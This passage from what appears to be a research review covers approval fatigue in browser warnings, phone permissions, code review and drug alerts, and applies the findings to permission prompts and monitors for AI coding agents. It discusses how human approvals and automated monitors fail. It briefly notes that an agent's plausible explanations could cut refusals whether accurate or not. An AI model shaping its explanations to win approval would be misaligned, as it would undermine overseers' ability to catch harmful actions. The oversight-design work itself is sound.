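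The same data show signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error in Chrome, a certificate from an issuer the browser doesn't recognise, made up 56% of warnings and had a click-through rate of 81.8%. Expired certificates made up 17.6% and had a rate of 57.4%. People also clicked through the common error faster, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. But frequency may not be the only cause. A site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises people on a site that used to work.

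Technically skilled users were not reliably more cautious. Linux users bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users bypassed 8.9%, although Linux gives no special protection against phishing. People who ran Chrome's daily test version, which Google intends for advanced users, bypassed 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the usual rate. The difference disappeared or reversed in some other comparisons. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that software developers will be careful with a coding agent's prompts just because they understand computers.

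### Making refusal easier

Google then tried to persuade more Chrome users to heed SSL warnings. In an early trial, it showed Firefox's warning in Chrome, and the share of people who turned back rose to 44%. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015) attributed between a third and a half of the difference between the two browsers' rates to warning design.

They then wrote a new warning in plain language. It replaced a paragraph about certificates with the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also changed the layout so that a bright blue button led back to safety and the link to proceed appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". To separate the effects of text and layout, they randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different warnings for a month in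 2014, with between 4,000 and 4,700 warnings in each group.

| Text | Layout | Share who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, and the layout accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% about four months later, which suggests that novelty was not the main reason for the rise.

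More people turned back, but their understanding of the danger barely improved. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues showed people the text of several warnings and asked what might happen if they ignored the message while checking email. The two possible answers were that a hacker might read the email (correct) and that the computer might get malware (wrong). With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, about the same as guessing, compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on Bank of America's site, most people chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

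The new layout clearly made people more likely to refuse (a change in bias, in signal detection terms). The study gives no evidence that it made them better at distinguishing real attacks from false alarms (sensitivity), because Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks. Some of the extra refusals protected people, and others kept them away from harmless sites. Refusing some harmless sites is reasonable for a browser, since the user usually loses only one page. An agent's permission prompt with a large "Refuse" button would probably also get more refusals, but many of them would stop work that the user wanted.

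Cookie banners show the same influence in the opposite direction, because most websites want visitors to agree. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found in a field experiment with 40 people that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) tested banners on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors and estimated that fewer than 0.1% would agree to third-party cookies if refusal were the default. Few people would have changed their views on privacy from one banner to the next, so their answers mostly reflect which choice took less effort.

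Chrome later applied a default of this kind to websites' requests to send notifications. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic et al., 2021) reports that these requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts and that desktop users granted about 10% of them. In 2020, Google began replacing the pop-up with a small indicator for people who usually refuse and on sites where most visitors refuse. In a test covering more than 100 million prompts, this change cut unnecessary actions on the prompts by up to 30% and reduced the grant rate by less than 5%. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, software can assume that answer and let the few who disagree change it.

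### Phone permissions, at installation and in use

Unlike with browser warnings, the right answer to a phone permission request often depends on the user's preferences. One person may be happy to share their location with a weather app, and another may not.

Android originally listed an app's permissions once, after the user had chosen the app and pressed "Download". The user could accept them all or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 observed users whose attention the researchers could assess, ten did not know the list existed, and another ten knew about it but didn't look. Three of those who knew but didn't look said they used to read it and had stopped.

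Few people understood the permissions they were accepting. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered all three questions about permissions correctly, though 53% of all answers included at least one correct choice, which suggests that many had a partial understanding. Still, a fifth of laboratory participants could give concrete details of a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

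Permission granted at installation also covers everything the app does later. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million uses of protected resources, about three-quarters of them while the app was invisible or the screen was off. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken at the time of some sensitive requests and asked whether they would have prevented the access. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. They thought just over half of the unwanted requests were irrelevant to the app's purpose.

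Asking about each of these accesses would have been impractical, since even those that exposed sensitive data, such as location or text messages, occurred more than 200 times an hour per person. Apple's iOS, and later Android, instead adopted the method of asking the first time an app requests a type of data and applying that answer from then on. An "always allow" rule for an AI agent works the same way, and it fails when a later request differs from the first.

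Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested how well a user's first permission decision predicted later ones. Over about a month, they asked 131 Android users once a day whether they would have permitted an access that had just occurred, and collected 4,224 answers. For the typical user, a rule based on the first answer agreed with later ones about 84% of the time. Just over half of the users allowed or denied nearly everything, and for them the rule was right about 93% of the time. The rest took more account of the circumstances, such as whether the app was visible, and for them the rule was right only about 64% of the time.

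Another difficulty is that the first request is often harmless. Wijesekera and colleagues cite their earlier finding that 79% of first-time requests reveal no sensitive information. For example, an app may only be checking whether the phone has a location service, but the user's approval also lets it read their location later without asking again.

They then trained a model to predict each person's answers from their previous answers and the context of the request. The model would decide when its confidence was high and ask the person when it was not. It agreed with people's answers about 95% of the time and needed fewer prompts than asking on first use. This is an early version of a monitor that escalates only doubtful cases, and it did well partly because the person's stated preference was the right answer by definition. That standard is fair for deciding which branches a developer wants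 to delete but poor for judging whether a script is dangerous, because a monitor trained to copy people's approvals would also copy their mistakes.

People refuse permission requests far less often when their answers take effect. Participants in the 2017 study wanted to deny 60% of requests, but they knew that their answers changed nothing. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 real permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries, on their own phones, over 30 days each. People denied 15.4% of requests when the app gave no explanation and 7.1% when it gave one. A real refusal can disable a feature that the user has just tried to use. That explains only part of the gap between the studies, because they covered different requests, and many in the 2017 study came from apps running in the background.

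After controlling for country, attitudes to privacy and other factors, Cao and colleagues found that people were more than twice as likely to deny a request they did not expect. About 29% of those who called themselves sensitive about privacy still denied few requests. This group predicted more accurately which permissions apps would ask for, so they may have approved some requests because they knew what to expect rather than because they weren't paying attention.

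Explanations need more caution. A good explanation helps people approve what they want, but the app's developer writes it and usually benefits from approval. Cao and colleagues cite a study of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the explanations stated the wrong purpose. An AI agent that explains its own request is in a similar position. If a plausible sentence halves refusals whether or not it is accurate, it could lower the catch rate, so it is safer for separate software to describe what a command will do. People also still need explanations when apps ask for permission at the time of use. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which combined settings from 4,636 Android users with interviews and surveys, found several common misunderstandings about how permissions work.

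### Why refusal rates differ

People refuse most when they believe the warning and lose little by obeying it.

| Dialog | Share refused | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Android request with an explanation | 7% | Often a feature of the app |
| UAC prompt in Windows Vista | 9–11% | Often a change they have just requested |
| Android request without an explanation | 15% | Often a feature of the app |
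| Chrome SSL warning, before and after redesign | 37%, then 62% | A visit to one site |
| Android request, hypothetical answer | 60% | Nothing |
| Malware warning, Chrome and Firefox | 77% and 93% | A visit to one page |

A coding agent's prompts most resemble Windows User Account Control prompts. In both, the user has started the task, most of the steps are harmless, and a refusal holds up the work, so a high approval rate is unsurprising, even among people who read every prompt. The malware figures show that people can stop most harmful actions, but nearly every warning in that system was correct. An agent's prompts can approach that accuracy only if a monitor removes most of the harmless ones first, and a monitor that accurate could often block the harmful action without asking.

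The evidence that people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts is less clear than the usual advice implies. Users kept approving about 90% of UAC prompts as the prompts became rarer, and the fast clicks on common SSL errors could have causes other than frequency. None of these studies varied the number of prompts and then measured how many harmful actions people caught. Cutting needless prompts still saves time, but field records don't show how much attention it restores.

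### Sign-in approvals and number matching

Sign-in requests are one of the few other cases where the right answer is known. Many organisations confirm a sign-in by asking the employee to approve it with a tap on their phone. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger the same request repeatedly. An employee who isn't signing in should always refuse.

Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Even at that low rate, attackers can succeed by targeting many users. If they hold the passwords of 100 employees and each employee has an independent 1% chance of approving, there is a 63% chance that at least one will approve.

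Microsoft's remedy was number matching, which it made mandatory for these requests in its Authenticator app in 2023. The sign-in screen shows a two-digit number, and the employee must type it into the phone. An employee who didn't start the sign-in can't see the number, so an absent-minded tap no longer lets the attacker in. The attacker can still call the employee and read the number out, or show it on a fake sign-in page.

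The method works because only the person signing in should be able to see the screen that shows the number. Asking a developer to copy a code from an agent's prompt would add effort without that benefit, since the code would appear whether or not the command was safe. A closer equivalent would be to ask the developer for something the agent has not displayed, such as which server's branches they meant to delete, and to run the command only if the answer matches its target.

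## Experiments on why people stop reading dialogs

In controlled experiments, researchers decide how many dialogs people see and which ones are dangerous. This lets them test whether people read a dialog before answering it and whether fewer prompts would make them read more carefully, which field records couldn't show. The results suggest several causes of careless approval, only some of which depend on how many prompts a person has just answered.

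### How quickly attention falls

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked the decline over a five-day working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner at the same time each day while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. On the first day, their eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points per image. By the fifth day the average had fallen to 7.35, and more than half of the fall had happened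 by day two.

Participants' attention recovered only partly overnight. Each repeat on the same day reduced the count by about 0.25, for a total drop of about 0.76 over a warning's four showings. The next morning the count rose by 0.37, roughly half of that drop. The brain scans also showed recovery on days two to four, but no significant recovery on day five.

Half of the warnings looked different each time they appeared, which the researchers call a polymorphic design. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, had tested 12 such changes in a scanner, and the researchers used the four that held attention best: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. The eye-tracking count fell by about 0.20 per repeat for these warnings, compared with 0.31 for warnings that always looked the same.

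### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

People who pay less attention to a dialog may still decide well, since they may recognise a dangerous request at a glance and refuse it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own Android phones for three weeks. Each weekday the students installed and ranked three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. The researchers had told them never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had used a quiz to check that they knew the list.

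The share of dangerous requests that students refused is therefore a true catch rate. It fell from 87% to 55% when the warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% when their appearance kept changing, so variation prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of those were about something dangerous, so approval fatigue can set in without dozens of prompts an hour or a long run of harmless ones. With the costs from the worked example and a 3% false-block rate, asking is best when the probability of harm is between 0.13% and 2.9% if the catch rate is 87%, but only between about 0.21% and 0.85% if the catch rate falls to 55%.

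Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so some may have stopped believing the warnings. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the group with changing warnings either, yet that group stayed much more careful. This is good evidence that habituation caused part of the decline, but disbelief could still account for the 11 points that the group with changing warnings lost. Users of AI agents may also stop believing warnings, because most of their approvals have no visible bad result.

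### Habituation to a warning nobody has seen before

People can also be habituated to a warning the first time they see it, if it looks like something they often dismiss. This is called generalisation. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested it with 600 people recruited online, who sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Each participant saw one security warning in place of a notification, apparently from the website that hosted the picture. Half saw it after their first picture and half after their fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications.

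| Security warning | Resemblance to the score notification | Accepted at first picture | Accepted at fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the user's location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Request to install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Offer to open a file containing macros | Low | 13% | 8% |
| Offer to save a program | Low | 3% | 3% |

These percentages are calculated from the odds that Vance and colleagues report. The rise for the location request is clear. The evidence for the extension is weaker, because the rise is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that acceptance could not fall. The other two changes are small enough to be due to chance.

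To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People who saw the duck at the fifteenth picture dismissed it no faster than people who saw it at the first. By contrast, people answered the location request in about 3.1 seconds at the fifteenth picture, compared with 4.2 at the first. So people hadn't simply got tired of the task, though they may have become absorbed in it. The warnings also differed in more than appearance. An offer to save a program makes little sense while sorting pictures of Batman, so people may have refused it because it was out of place.

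*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, reports two field experiments and another fMRI study. It finds that generalisation weakens when a warning looks different from ordinary notifications or requires a different action from the user. It also argues that generalisation is unconscious, so it can occur even when people could tell warnings from notifications if asked.

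Coding agents are prone to this problem because the approval prompt for a dangerous command usually has the same frame and buttons as the one for a harmless command, and both may resemble other notifications in the developer's editor. A distinct design for high-risk prompts should help, as long as few prompts use it.

### Learned consent and interruptions

People also learn that some dialogs, such as software licence agreements, have only one useful answer. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* estimated that at most 8% of one company's users read its agreement in full, and noted that people have little reason to spend time on something they have no choice about.

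Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested whether this habit spreads to dialogs that do offer a choice. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool consent requests with different wording and buttons. People consented more often the more the dialog resembled a licence agreement. Polite wording and buttons that made the decision look voluntary reduced consent, although earlier social psychology suggested that politeness would increase it. The researchers think fewer people accepted these versions by reflex because they looked less like an agreement that people must accept.

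The habit differs from habituation because it concerns what people think the dialog is for. Someone may notice a bright new permission prompt and still press "Allow" because they have learned that pressing it lets them get on with their work. A prompt that offers a useful alternative, such as "delete local branches only", may weaken the habit more than a new colour would.

People may ignore a warning that comes at a bad time, even if they have never seen one before. *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* (Schneier on Security, 2016) describes a study by Brigham Young University and Google Chrome engineers in which up to 90% of people disregarded warnings that appeared while they were typing, watching a video or uploading files. The researchers attributed this to dual-task interference, which means that people perform worse when they try to do even two simple things at once. An agent's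 prompts often arrive while its user is busy with something else. Software could hold some of them until the user pauses, but the agent would have to wait or work on something else.

### When harm is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying hard to find them. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

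In later experiments, Wolfe traced most of this to a shift in bias rather than a loss of sensitivity. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty button presses. But Wolfe's group then found that with more realistic luggage images, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. Letting users take back an approval for a short time might therefore catch slips, but probably not failures to see the danger.

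This effect matters for how a monitor and a person divide the work. If the monitor filters out harmless actions and sends the rest to a person, harmful prompts become a larger share of what the person sees, and the person should catch more of them. Harmful prompts become rarer if the monitor instead blocks dangerous actions and asks about everything else, so the person should miss a larger share. An organisation that adds a good monitor but keeps its old approval prompts could therefore make its human reviewers worse at catching the harmful actions that still reach them.

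Planted prompts could help keep users attentive as well as measure their attention. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays partly for this reason. Planting prompts for users of AI agents would take up their time, and it might teach them to spot the planted commands instead of dangerous ones.

The vigilance decrement is a different effect, in which people detect less the longer they watch for something that seldom happens. In Mackworth's 1948 experiment, people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. This finding applies less to approval prompts than to a developer who lets an agent run freely and watches its output for problems, because a prompt stops the work until someone answers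 it.

### The first prompt of the day

Some of these effects should not impair people's answers to their first prompt of the day. The vigilance decrement should not have set in yet, because they have not been watching for long, and a night's rest reverses part of habituation.

The other explanations predict failure from the start. In the eye-tracking study, participants had recovered only half of their lost attention by the next morning. Generalisation and learned consent depend on years of other dialogs, and an interruption can cause failure at any time. The prevalence effect requires only that users expect harm to be rare, as most users of an agent will after a few uneventful days. In a laboratory study by Krol and colleagues (2012), summarised by Vance and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

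An hourly limit on prompts or a required break would therefore address only part of the problem. In the simulations described earlier, a reviewer starts with a perfect or rising catch rate and tires later, which is probably too optimistic about the first few prompts.

### Designs that force attention

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, compared active and passive warnings by sending simulated phishing emails to 60 people. Of those who saw an active warning, which blocked the page until they made a choice, 79% heeded it. Only one person heeded a passive warning, which let people carry on without answering. Approval prompts are active warnings, so agents that use them already have this benefit.

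In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues tested two redesigned SSL warnings against three existing ones with 100 people. On a bank's website, about 90% of participants ignored the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 45% ignored the better of the new designs. The researchers thought even 45% was far too many. They recommended that browsers block unsafe connections and stop showing warnings in harmless situations, so that people would seldom have to decide.

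Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tried to draw people's attention to the one line of a dialog that mattered. In their first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games reached a dialog asking to install Microsoft's Silverlight software. The dialog named the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". Some dialogs coloured the line with the publisher's name. Others disabled the install option until the person had waited, swiped the mouse across the name or retyped it.

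A separate experiment with 872 people tested whether the designs still worked after repetition. Participants dismissed the same dialog over and over for about two and a half minutes. Then its key line changed to an instruction to press "No".

| Design | Refused fake publisher | Refused real publisher | Followed the new instruction at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 39% | 37% | 14% |
| Key line in yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 15% |
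| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 69% | 40% | 59% |
| Swipe across the key line | 64% | 44% | 58% |
| Retype the key line | 68% | 40% | 73% |

The ordinary dialog was almost useless as a safeguard. People refused the fake publisher only two percentage points more often than the real one, so most refusals had nothing to do with the danger. Retyping widened the gap to 27 points, so it improved sensitivity, which Google's redesign of the SSL warning was not shown to do. The swipe design did well in the repetition test, but its advantage over the ordinary dialog in this experiment was not statistically significant.

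The yellow line did nearly as well as the best designs when people first saw it, but after repetition it did no better than the ordinary dialog. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated the test with different amounts of exposure. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Some designs that imposed a delay also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the key text did not. Those results cover a single short session, so they don't show whether the benefit would last for months.

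A longer wait didn't help either. In another of the 2013 experiments, a game asked for access to the user's files. Doubling the wait from five to ten seconds made people refuse more often, but they also refused harmless requests more often, so the extra delay mainly discouraged them from granting access.

The best designs took longer to complete, and retyping was the slowest. The median first swipe took 37 seconds because people had to learn what to do, but this fell to under five seconds with practice, and the lasting delay was three or four seconds per dialog. In the worked example, an extra four seconds is worthwhile at the point of greatest doubt if it widens the gap between the catch rate and the false-block rate by about 1.3 percentage points. A small part of the improvement in these experiments would be enough. The same delay would be much harder to justify on every harmless command.

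### From laboratory dialogs to agent prompts

*Improving Computer Security Dialogs* notes that people take more risks in experiments than in daily life. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an online-banking experiment in which two-thirds of role-playing participants ignored every sign of danger, compared with one-third of those who used their own passwords. Absolute failure rates in laboratory studies are therefore probably higher than they would be for a developer working on a live system. Comparisons between designs are more reliable, because every group in an experiment has the same low stakes.

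Most of the experiments were also short. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?*, found the same pattern of habituation across a working week as in single sessions, and concluded that short studies are valid substitutes for longer ones. Their result supports the finding that people habituate, but doesn't show how strong the effect eventually becomes. A developer may use an agent for a year, and even three weeks of changing warnings can't show whether people would eventually ignore the changing ones too. In the phone study, the researchers had to introduce new variations every four days to keep the design novel.

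The experiments give little support for the idea that people will keep reading an agent's prompts because each shows a different command. In the phone study, the permissions changed from app to app, and in the repetition test, the key line included a running count of dismissed dialogs. People still stopped reading, because the part that changed had seldom mattered before.

The dangers in these experiments were also easy to recognise. A careful reader can see that "Miicr0s0ft" is wrong, but a developer can read every line of a script and still miss what it does. Even paying attention to the fake publisher's name did not always stop people from installing the software. Of the 31 people who retyped the name and then installed the software, 23 could pick out the fake name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd spelling often said their antivirus software would protect them.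 Developers who trust a sandbox or a monitor may reason the same way.

To force attention, the software must also identify the line that matters. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues chose that line themselves, but an agent's permission system would have to find it in each new command. This is easiest when the monitor has already identified the detail in doubt. In the branch-deletion case, for example, it could make the developer retype the server's name.

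## Approvals at work: code review and hospital alerts

Most people in dialog experiments have no training in judging the requests they see, and little to lose if they answer badly. Programmers who review code and doctors who prescribe drugs have that training, and their mistakes can be expensive or dangerous. They also leave records of how often they approve and sometimes of whether they were right.

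### What code reviewers find

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the shared project. The change usually arrives as a pull request, which bundles the edited files with a description. The reviewer can comment, ask for changes or approve. After approval, someone merges the change into the project.

In the 1970s, code review meant a group going through code line by line in long meetings. Most companies now use a lighter version, in which colleagues read the change on screen when they have time. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied what this lighter review achieves. They observed and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

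People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects. But only a small proportion of review comments were about defects, and those mainly concerned small, low-level logic errors. Reviews also had benefits that people initially valued less, such as spreading knowledge of the code and producing better solutions to problems.

Comments show only what reviewers found, so these results don't give the share of defects they caught. Serious defects may have been rare because developers had already tested their code. But Bacchelli and Bird also found that understanding the change and its context was key to any review, and that existing tools mostly didn't help with this. A reviewer who doesn't know the rest of the project can spot a reversed comparison sign, but may not realise that the change breaks something in another file.

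### Code review once AI writes the code

AI has greatly increased the amount of code people have to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

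| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.46. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

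The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but silently approved about twice as many as before. Based on the figures in the table, silent approvals rose from about 56% to about 69% of the pull requests that a person reviewed. Some of these approvals may still have been careful, since a good change may need no comment and the AI reviewers may have already raised the obvious points. But the typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines over the same period. People reviewed more and larger changes without commenting on more of them, as one would expect if they had a fixed amount of time for careful reading.

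The thinner review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure captures undiscovered defects, outages or code that has become harder to maintain. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new.

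The flat revert rate has at least three possible explanations. The lost human reviews may have caught few mistakes serious enough to revert, the automated reviews may have caught those mistakes instead, or the damage may not have surfaced yet. Under either of the first two, the company could give up some human approvals with little harm, but only the second depends on having a good automated reviewer. The study can't distinguish between them because the company cut human review and added automated review at the same time.

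AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The decline affected everyone's code and came from the number of changes rather than from special trust in AI.

Data from other organisations show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. Human comments per thousand lines fell much further. By June 2026, they were at 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and 46% for the rest. Some of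 the rest probably contained undetected AI-written code, which would help explain why the two groups followed similar trends.

Many changes written by agents get no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human participation. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent rather than direct feedback on the code. These figures probably understate how often people check the code, because a developer who directed the agent may have reviewed its work before merging without leaving a record.

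Less review would matter less if reviewers focused on the riskiest changes, but open-source projects don't seem to do this. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of pull requests made by a person working with AI came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though the contributors may not have known the code well.

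Reviewers have also started using AI to read code changes. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. Most (67%) edited, checked or discussed the comments it drafted. But a person who reads a change through an AI summary is likely to miss whatever the summary leaves out. If the same kind of model has already reviewed the change, that person's approval adds less protection than an independent reading would.

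### Why a finished change is easier to judge than a command

A code reviewer usually has more information than a developer who answers an agent's permission prompt. In Bacchelli and Bird's study, Microsoft's review tool showed participants the change author's description, a list of the changed files, the exact edits, and other reviewers' comments. Reviewers can usually also see whether automated tests passed. A prompt that shows one command in the middle of a task gives the developer much less information, since whether the command makes sense may depend on what the agent plans to do next.

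The reviewer also has more time. A developer can work on something else while a pull request waits, but an agent usually stops until somebody answers its prompt. One review can also cover the result of dozens of commands, so it takes much less human time per command. And a mistaken approval usually does less harm, because the team can revert the change.

In the loss formula, reviewing a finished change has a lower c, a lower H and probably a higher d than approving each command that produced it. This supports Anthropic's choice to have developers inspect an agent's file edits afterwards.

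Code review can't replace every check, though, because it covers only what ends up in the code. If an agent deletes a shared branch, emails a customer or spends money along the way, the pull request won't show it, and reverting the code won't undo it. Reverting also won't undo the effects of code that has already run, such as a faulty script that deleted customer records.

If trained reviewers with context and time mostly comment on small mistakes, a developer who glances at a long script in an approval prompt between other tasks will probably be no better at catching serious defects.

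### How doctors respond to drug alerts

Doctors in many hospitals order drugs through software that checks each order against the patient's record. If the software detects a problem, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination, it shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list. Overriding an alert is equivalent to approving an agent's action, so the override rate corresponds to the approval rate.

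*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Unlike most field data on permission prompts, many of these studies also checked whether the overrides were appropriate. Pharmacists or doctors typically compared the stated reason for each override with the patient's chart and clinical guidelines. They judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

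Averages hide large differences between types of alert. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient care and used the same method for each type. The last column of this table is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the judges considered inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Clinicians overrode | Judges considered the override appropriate | Inappropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
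|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were right and nearly all of the kidney overrides were wrong. A hospital should therefore show fewer allergy alerts and make kidney alerts harder to override, but it would miss this difference if it looked only at override rates.

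Blocking orders automatically would do the most damage with allergy alerts. Clinicians appropriately overrode 71% of these alerts, so if the software had blocked every order that triggered one, at least 71% of the blocks would have been mistakes. For kidney alerts, the equivalent figure is about 9%. Both figures are minimums because some of the alerts that clinicians obeyed may also have been wrong.

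These results don't transfer easily from one workplace to another. In the outpatient study, judges considered only 12% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts appropriate, but in a study of intensive care units by Wong and colleagues, the figure was 82%. The patients, alerts and criteria may all have differed. Organisations that use AI agents likewise shouldn't expect one rule to suit every team's projects, and should check a sample of the rule's blocks in each team.

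Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. According to a summary by CRICO, a medical malpractice insurer, Wong and colleagues found that inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential injuries from drugs. This doesn't prove that the overrides caused the injuries, but it suggests that the judges' ratings of appropriateness were relevant to patient safety. The researchers recommended removing the alerts that clinicians override appropriately.

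Even widely ignored alerts can be useful. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by a US government health agency, found moderate evidence that ordering systems with drug alerts reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries. A doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten may still catch a serious mistake with the tenth. But AHRQ couldn't estimate the net benefit, because most studies measured only the benefits or only the side effects.

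### Too many alerts, or the same ones again

Hospital records can also help explain why clinicians ignore alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. It distinguished overload, in which people receive more information than they can sort through, from desensitisation, in which people respond less to the same alert over time.

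The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted about 19% of them. For each one-reminder increase in a clinician's average per visit, the chance of accepting any given reminder was 30% lower. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in that share. The number of patients or visits had no clear effect on acceptance.

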